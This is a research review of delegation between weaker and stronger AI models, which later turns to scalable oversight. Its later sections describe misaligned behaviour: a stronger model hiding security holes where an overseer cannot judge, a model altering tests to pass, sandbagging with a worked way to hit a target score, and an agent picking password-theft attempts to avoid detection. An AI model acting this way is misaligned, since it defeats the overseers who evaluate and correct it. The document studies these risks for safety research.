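The reward for failed attempts encourages the small model to call the large one on questions that neither can answer, which a good delegation rule would avoid. The team also removed training questions that the large model failed more than half the time, so the small model had little chance to learn when calling won't help.

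On six mathematics tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% before training. After training, and with help from an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 49.5%. The larger model averaged 54.1% alone, so the pair closed about 60% of the gap, although the larger model wrote only 1.07% of the tokens in the shared answers.

Well-timed calls don't explain all of this gain. Ordinary reinforcement learning without help raised the small model's average to 44.1%, and Huang and colleagues found that their trained model beat the baselines on easier tests even when it couldn't call the large model. The 1.07% also understates the large model's computation, because the large model has to read the answer so far each time it takes over. A simpler reward, 1 for a right answer minus the large model's share of the tokens, gave 49.3% with the large model producing 0.43% of the tokens, so the more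 elaborate reward hardly seems worth using.

### One score before, during and after the handover

Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, used a single score for several decisions. They tested it on OSWorld, a set of tasks that a model does on a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. They first ran each weaker model on 99 practice tasks and recorded its internal activations during successful and failed work. For a new activation $h$, the score is

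$$u(h) = d^2_{\text{success}}(h) - d^2_{\text{failure}}(h)$$

where each $d$ is the distance from $h$ to the average activation in successful or failed work, adjusted for how much activations normally vary. A high score means that the model's current state looks more like its past failures.

If the score is high before the task starts, the system sends the task straight to Claude Opus 5. Otherwise, the weaker model begins, and the system recomputes the score after each of its actions, handing the rest of the task to Opus if the score is too high. After a handover, the weaker model still works out what it would do next at every third step. If the score is unusually high at that point, the system discards Opus's planned action and tells Opus to think again, without ever showing it the weaker model's suggestion.

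These are the results with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the weaker model. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| System | Success | Cost per task | Random delegation at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no handovers | 41.2% | $0.14 | |
| Handover before the start only | 59.9% | $0.31 | 56.1% |
| Handover during the task only | 71.7% | $0.42 | 65.0% |
| Handover at either time | 67.9% | $0.41 | 64.0% |
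| Handover at either time, plus monitoring | 73.7% | $0.41 | 64.6% |
| Opus alone | 72.9% | $0.51 | |

The full system matched Opus at 19% lower cost. Its one advantage over Opus alone was a second copy of Opus that divided every task into smaller goals and checked whether the working model had met them. That extra work is also why the system costs $0.14 per task even without any handovers.

The run with monitoring had 15 more successes in 262 tasks than the run without it, a gain of 5.7 points, but only five of those came from tasks on which the monitor intervened. On the other tasks, monitoring changed nothing that Opus could see, so the other ten successes must come from chance differences between the two runs. Ten tasks is almost four points, as much as the lead over random delegation in the version without monitoring.

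Results from all four weaker models give the score stronger support, with the full system beating random delegation by 6.6 to 11.9 points at the same rate of handovers. The score was still a weak guide during a task, with an AUROC of 0.61 for one weaker model and 0.58 for another. Wang and colleagues also point out that the score estimates the weaker model's risk of failure rather than the gain from delegating, so it can waste calls on tasks that Opus fails too.

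### Asking for advice and keeping control

With Anthropic's advisor tool, the weaker model keeps control of the task. The stronger model's advice is usually 400 to 700 tokens long, so the weaker model writes most of the output at its lower price.

In Anthropic's own tests, Sonnet with Opus as advisor solved 2.7 percentage points more of a multilingual programming benchmark than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. But Sonnet alone used extended reasoning, while the advised version ran without it and received special coding instructions, so the advice may not explain all of the gain or saving. Haiku with an Opus advisor scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone on BrowseComp, but Anthropic reports that it cost 85% less per task.

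According to *Advisor tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation, the advisor is most useful early, after the weaker model has looked through a few files but before it settles on an approach. The documentation also recommends consulting the advisor later, such as when errors recur or when the model is considering a change of approach.

Without extra instructions, models tend to call too rarely in some kinds of work, especially coding. The company has tried several remedies, and these are its internal figures:

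- A reminder in the second turn, if Haiku 4.5 hadn't yet called, raised its success rate by about 7 points. The reminder made no measurable difference to Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's success rate.
- On work where models normally made their first call in the seventh turn or later, the same early reminder went with a drop of 3 to 4 points.
- A set of instructions that required Haiku to consult the advisor before changing any file raised its success rate on coding by about 7.5 points. Similar instructions lowered accuracy on web research by about 4 points.

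The rule about changing files applies even to one-line edits, so Haiku doesn't have to judge whether a task is difficult. The gain on coding suggests that Haiku had been failing some tasks because it misjudged when to ask for help. But a fixed rule can also do worse than Haiku's own judgement, as it did on web research.

### The model's judgement or outside signs

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have published a test of how often models using its tool ask for help too late or not at all. The closest independent evidence comes from *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026). In its system, ARIA, Gemini 3 Flash does the work, but a small separate program, rather than Flash, decides when to consult Gemini 3.1 Pro.

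The program decided whether to ask for help based only on how far along the task was, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether the advisor had already helped. With four stages, three kinds of output (clean, error or none yet) and two possibilities for earlier help (given or not), there were 24 situations. On practice tasks, the program received a reward of 1 for each success and a penalty for each consultation. It learned the average value of asking and of not asking in each situation, and afterwards chose the option with the higher value.

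On SWE-bench Verified, Flash solved 18.0% of the test problems alone, Pro solved 62.0%, and Flash with ARIA solved 48.0% at about half of Pro's cost. Randomly splitting the problems between the two models would have given about 32% for the same cost. ARIA closed 44% of the gap between Flash and Pro on Terminal-Bench and 81% on a simulation of telephone-company customer service.

Sowietzki and colleagues also compared ARIA with three other ways of timing advice: at random moments, on a schedule based on Anthropic's recommendations, and whenever the language model coordinating the work decided to ask. ARIA recovered more of the gap relative to its cost than any of these. But each benchmark had only 40 or 50 test tasks, so the size of ARIA's lead is uncertain.

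Outside signs also have the advantage of not depending on how readily a model asks for help. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that the confidence below which models escalate a decision differed by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and by 25 points between two sizes of Qwen3.5. An operator who upgrades the weaker model could therefore get far more or far fewer calls for help without changing anything else. The same study brought models' decisions close to the best possible by having them reason at length and telling them the costs, but its tasks were simple yes-or-no predictions.

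Tool errors and stalls are good evidence that a model is stuck. In one OSWorld task, the weaker model kept clicking in an unresponsive window while trying to make the fonts in a presentation match. LEASH handed the task to Opus at step 11, and Opus completed it by writing a short program. A simple count of repeated actions might also have detected the stall.

But a model may be about to fix an error on its own, and a program can run without errors while solving the wrong problem. Catching that second kind of failure requires some judgement of the work itself, and confident mistakes are also hard to detect from a model's internal signals. A sensible system would use outside signs, such as errors, to catch a model that is stuck, and fixed checkpoints, such as a review before delivery, to catch work that only looks right.

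### Advice or a handover

An unnecessary request for advice through Anthropic's tool typically uses 1,400 to 1,800 output tokens, including the advisor's hidden reasoning. These tokens, and those the advisor reads in the record, are billed at the stronger model's rates. An unnecessary handover means paying those rates for the rest of the job, so a system can reasonably ask for advice on weaker evidence than it would need for a handover. But advice only works if the weaker model can carry it out.

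In the ten-step example, handing over after step five cost 0.25. Suppose advice costs 0.03 and the weaker model's remaining five steps cost 0.05. Advice is the better choice if it raises the weaker model's chance of success from 70% to more than 83%. If continuing from the weaker model's record would lower the stronger model's chance of success by ten percentage points, advice only has to raise the weaker model's chance above 73%.

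Ganz and colleagues found that a weaker model benefits from a stronger model's work, which is another reason to prefer advice. However, an advisor reads the weaker model's record and may be misled by it, so there is reason to ask early, while the record is short.

*AgentCollab* (2026) combines the two approaches. The large model takes the first few steps, then hands over to the small one. When the small model judges that it is no longer making progress, the large model takes over for a limited number of steps and then hands back control. This limits the compute used by each intervention, but the timing again depends on the small model's judgement of its own progress.

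None of these experiments compared advice with a handover at the same moment in the same task. If a weaker model is still failing after getting advice, the safest option on present evidence is to have the stronger model start the original task from scratch. This solved the most problems with both the Claude and the GPT pair, and it cost only 4 to 18 cents more than using the stronger model from the beginning.

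## What does this mean for overseeing stronger models?

Having the stronger model restart a task makes sense only if the operator trusts that model. AI safety researchers also study cases where a weaker model or a person checks the work of a stronger model that nobody fully trusts. This overseer will sometimes meet work it can't judge, such as a long program with a subtle security hole. If it recognises that it can't judge the program, it can call in a human specialist or a somewhat stronger model that the operator still trusts. Otherwise, it may approve the program with the security hole still in it.

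Researchers call the wider problem *scalable oversight*. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, for example by having models debate each other or criticise their own answers. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's plans, Pfau calls existing methods inadequate even if no model is trying to deceive anyone.

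### Where the comparison with routing breaks down

The delegation rule described earlier assumes that the stronger model is trying to help. Let $h$ be the probability that it is, and $d$ the damage it does if it isn't, measured in failed tasks. Delegating is then worthwhile when

$$hs - (1-h)d - c > w$$

Suppose a success is worth 1, the weaker model succeeds 60% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 95% of the time, and a call costs 0.05. If the weaker model can trust the stronger one completely, delegating is worth 0.90 and keeping the task is worth 0.60. But if there is a 1% chance that the stronger model will plant a security hole that does as much harm as 50 failed tasks, delegating is worth only 0.39, and the weaker model should keep the task. Self-knowledge gives the weaker model only its own success rate, $w$, so it could know its limits perfectly and still delegate when it shouldn't.

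People often delegate despite doubts like this. An investor may use a financial adviser who earns commission, because the adviser's skill outweighs the conflict of interest. But that is reasonable only while the possible loss is limited. If an overseer can't judge a program and relies on an assessment from the model that wrote it, the possible loss has no such limit.

An untrustworthy model can also choose where to misbehave. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 programs, can't judge 20 of them, and recognises that it can't judge 18 of those. If flaws occur at random, few will fall in the remaining two. But a model that can predict which two they are can hide flaws in them every time. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* warns that a monitor's failures might be concentrated in the cases where the other model behaves maliciously. Average measures such as AUROC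 would then make the overseer look much safer than it is.

This could happen without any plan to deceive. Anthropic gives the example of a student who is more intelligent than their teacher. The student may learn to write answers that get high marks, even while knowing they are flawed. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes earlier research that raised a similar concern, that strong models may behave as their weak supervisors expect but misbehave in areas the supervisors can't evaluate.

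Routing also relies on someone being able to grade answers. Nearly all the thresholds and trained routers in the earlier experiments needed graded examples. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that nobody can directly evaluate performance on the hardest tasks in alignment research and other work without clear-cut answers. The paper also expresses doubt that debate and similar methods will solve this problem, because they have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

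Oversight has an advantage over routing because the stronger model has already done the work. A router has to predict whether the stronger model would disagree with the weaker one, whereas an overseer can attempt the task and compare the results. The overseer may also be able to use the stronger model's internal activations, which Anthropic says are difficult for a model to control. A monitor trained on artificial examples of bad behaviour might still miss real cases.

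### Using weak labels only where they are needed

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, changed the weak-to-strong experiment so that the strong student no longer learned from all of its supervisor's labels. The student was Qwen-14B, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. The method works like this:

1. Qwen-14B answers questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, and a program marks the answers. The model learns from these marks to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. This is the P(IK) measure that Kadavath and colleagues introduced.
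2. On new questions without marks, if the predicted chance of success is above 80%, Qwen-14B's own answer becomes the training label.
3. On the other questions, the label comes from the weak supervisor, with a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions.
4. Qwen-14B trains on the combined labels.

The table shows performance gap recovered on three tests that the team converted to yes-or-no questions. The other methods used weak labels throughout but changed how the student learned from them.

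| Weak supervisor | Test | Plain weak labels | Best rival method | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ (science) | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ (reading) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (common sense) | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Selective labels came first every time, although their narrowest lead, on BoolQ, was only 0.06 percentage points of accuracy. But the method also used the marked ARC questions, which its rivals didn't have. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, Lang and colleagues tested a version that trained on those questions but still used a weak label for every new question. It recovered 0.64 of the gap on SciQ, 0.33 on BoolQ and 0.30 on CosmosQA. So about three quarters of the selective method's improvement over plain weak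 labels on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA appeared without any selection.

It is also strange to ask a weak supervisor for help with yes-or-no questions, because the system can simply reverse an answer that is probably wrong. One example asks whether "acid snow" is the right name for what forms when certain gases dissolve in rain. Qwen-14B's predicted chance of judging this correctly was 13%. If that figure is accurate, the opposite answer has an 87% chance of being right, so the system should use it. Instead it uses the label from GPT-2, the weak supervisor, which was right only 65% of the time on SciQ.

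The predictions were less useful on harder and less familiar material. After training only on ARC, their AUROC was 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.80 on the other two tests, but 0.64 on a test of ambiguous pronouns and 0.48 on school mathematics, which is slightly worse than chance. Training on the mathematics questions raised the mathematics score to 0.69, but this requires an answer key for the kind of task an overseer can't mark.

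In this design, the weak supervisor doesn't need to predict when it will be wrong. It labels every question, and the stronger model's predicted success determines which labels count. Those are the labels for questions that are hard for the stronger model, where the weak supervisor is probably least accurate too.

The design also assumes that the stronger model answers honestly. The model learned to predict its success on science questions, where it had no incentive to mislead. An overseer could learn very little from a high score on a question about the model's own intentions. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that deception by strong models could undermine the method.

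### A weak critic instead of a weak judge

A weaker model may be able to usefully criticise work that it can't reliably mark. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The criticism could be as general as a suggestion to check a boundary case. On GPQA Diamond (science) and IFEval (following instructions), a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticised the answers of a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model. On 60 AIME mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B's answers, though it solved only 40% of the problems by itself.

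| Test | One answer, no critic | One answer, revised after criticism | Any of 16 right, no critic | Any of 16 right, after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The last two columns count a question as solved if any of 16 answers is right, which helps a user only if someone can identify the right answer. With a single answer, criticism made a large difference only on IFEval, and the AIME gain was two problems.

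Jin and colleagues didn't test what happens when the strong model revises its answer without any criticism, so some of the gain may come from having a second look. Another of their tests suggests that the second look matters a lot on IFEval. They reused criticism that had, where possible, led the strong model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Even with this harmful criticism, the 16-answer score was 88.0%, which preserves most of the gain from 77.8% to 90.8%. On GPQA Diamond, harmful criticism brought the score down to 83.3%, about the same as with no criticism, so the content of the criticism seems to have mattered there.

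Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to do without the critic. The training taught a model to write, without seeing any criticism, what it would have written after seeing it. On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there. On 121 science questions, a smaller Qwen model's score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but ended at 39.3% after ten rounds. They report the peak as the result.

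The training used a piece of criticism only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. Checking whether the answer was correct requires an answer key, so the experiment doesn't show how to train a model on work that nobody can mark.

A weak critic needs to know less than a judge because it only has to identify what is worth checking. It doesn't need to recognise its own mistaken criticisms if the strong model can identify and ignore them. But this safeguard depends on the strong model trying to produce the right answer. A model that was hiding a security hole could use the criticism to learn what the overseer had noticed and hide the hole better. Someone also still has to decide whether to accept the final program.

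### Would better self-knowledge make models safer?

An overseer that knew its limits would probably less often approve a bad program with confidence, and would ask for help before the damage was done. The same knowledge would help a model that does the work. If developers use AI to help with alignment research, they may receive long, persuasive arguments with mistakes that nobody notices. A model that doubted the right steps could check them or point them out to the developers.

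Some people also argue that *metacognitive skills*, the habits of monitoring and managing one's own thinking, would make a model's good behaviour more consistent. A coding model that can't get its program to pass the tests might consider altering the tests. Checking that idea against its instructions would reveal the conflict. The model could make the same check before saving a new goal to long-term memory, where a bad goal might affect everything it did afterwards.

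One objection is that these habits can stabilise good values but can't create them, so a model with bad values would pursue them more consistently. Flattery may also persist, because it comes from training models to please people as well as from poor self-monitoring. Any improvement might then appear mainly in coding, where customers can test whether the answer works. The same skills would also make models more capable in general, and it is hard to say whether the safety benefits would come first. It is also unclear how much self-monitoring a capable model needs. A system can be excellent at algebra with very little, and developers could learn more by deliberately training capable models that lack it.

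Barkan and colleagues warn more specifically that a model that can foresee failure can choose harmful actions more effectively. Suppose an agent has ten possible ways to steal a password, three of which would work, and one failed attempt alerts the defenders. If it can't tell which would work, its first attempt will fail 70% of the time, whereas an agent that can tell will try only those three and avoid alerting the defenders. They think poor self-knowledge currently limits this kind of risk, but that models' self-knowledge could improve quickly.

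Poor self-knowledge also makes it harder for a model to *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test, perhaps to appear less dangerous. Suppose a model wants to score 50 on a test of 100 questions. It believes it can answer all of them but can answer only 70. It gets 50 wrong on purpose and tries the other 50, but answers only about 35 of those correctly. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot their target scores by enough for evaluators to notice.

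This protection could disappear easily. A model that knew its true success rate was 70% could try 71 questions and score about 50, without knowing which ones it would get right. It would need only an accurate estimate of its average success rate, which Kim and Moon's models learned after modest training. The password thief needs discrimination, the ability to tell which attempts will succeed, which researchers have found harder to improve.

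Teaching a small overseer to recognise its limits carries little risk, because it can't do much harm alone. The most capable models would gain more from the same training if they acted as attackers. Developers could therefore start with the overseers, but they probably can't confine the training to small models for long, since users also want large models to admit when they don't know something.

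### Testing an overseer's self-knowledge

Burns and colleagues asked whether a weak supervisor could get good work from a stronger model. The reverse question is whether a weak model can tell when a judgement needs a stronger one. Anthropic's list of research directions includes a closely related project, which is to find ways to automatically detect inputs that a strong model understands and a weak one doesn't. The list describes this problem as unexplored, as far as its authors know. An overseer with such a detector could ask for help without having to notice its own ignorance. Noorani and colleagues built disagreement predictors that do part of this job, but disagreement alone doesn't show which model understands the input.

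Good test tasks are hard to find. According to *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, they should come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate directly, and still have a known answer. Such tasks are easier to find when a weak model takes the place of the human overseer, because many real tasks are too hard for a small model but not for the researchers who grade them. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for tests of AI performance where expertise, cost or time limits what human evaluators can do, and for tests against models that may try to deceive.

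The most useful experiment would measure how well an overseer delegates as the gap in ability widens. One small model would review answers from a series of increasingly capable models. It would accept each answer, reject it or refer it to an expert, simulated by the answer key. Researchers would show the small model equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model, because the stronger models would otherwise give it fewer mistakes to find.

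The results would have to separate self-knowledge from skill. Suppose the overseer can refer 20 of 100 answers. Without referrals, it would misjudge 20 answers at a small gap and 40 at a large one. Random referral would leave 16 and 32 mistakes, while perfect referral would leave none and 20. If the overseer leaves 8 mistakes at the small gap and 26 at the large one, both results are halfway between random and perfect referral, so it is just as good at choosing which answers to refer even though it has become a worse judge.

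If recognising one's limits requires the missing skill, this measure should fall towards zero as the gap widens. If recognising them depends mostly on noticing unfamiliar material, the measure could fall at first and then recover, because work far beyond the overseer may look obviously strange. A moderate gap would then be the most dangerous, because the work would look familiar enough for the overseer to miss something without noticing, as the evening-class student misses an idiom in the Hungarian poem.

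Existing work measures how often overseers succeed against stronger systems. *Thinking Out Loud* cites research that expressed the gap between overseer and system in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. Overseers succeeded less than 52% of the time against systems rated 400 points higher, a gap at which a chess player would expect to lose about ten games for each one won. A low success rate doesn't show whether the overseers could have known that the task was beyond them.

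Researchers should also repeat the experiment with a stronger model that is trying to get wrong answers past the overseer and has seen a record of the overseer's earlier mistakes. If the overseer refers honest mistakes much more often than deliberate ones, results from cost-saving routers will be a poor guide to the overseer's safety.

Another version would train the overseer with a method like that of Yang and colleagues, check that its verdicts were no more accurate than before, and see whether it approved fewer bad answers. Researchers could use the format of Ackerman's Delegate Game and vary the teammate's ability.

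Barkan and colleagues propose an experiment to test the opposing argument. They would ask models to predict their success at writing harmful code that a monitor won't catch, then have them try, to measure how reliably models can recognize a real opportunity to do so. Running these tests before and after training a model to know its limits would show whether the training also helps it avoid getting caught.
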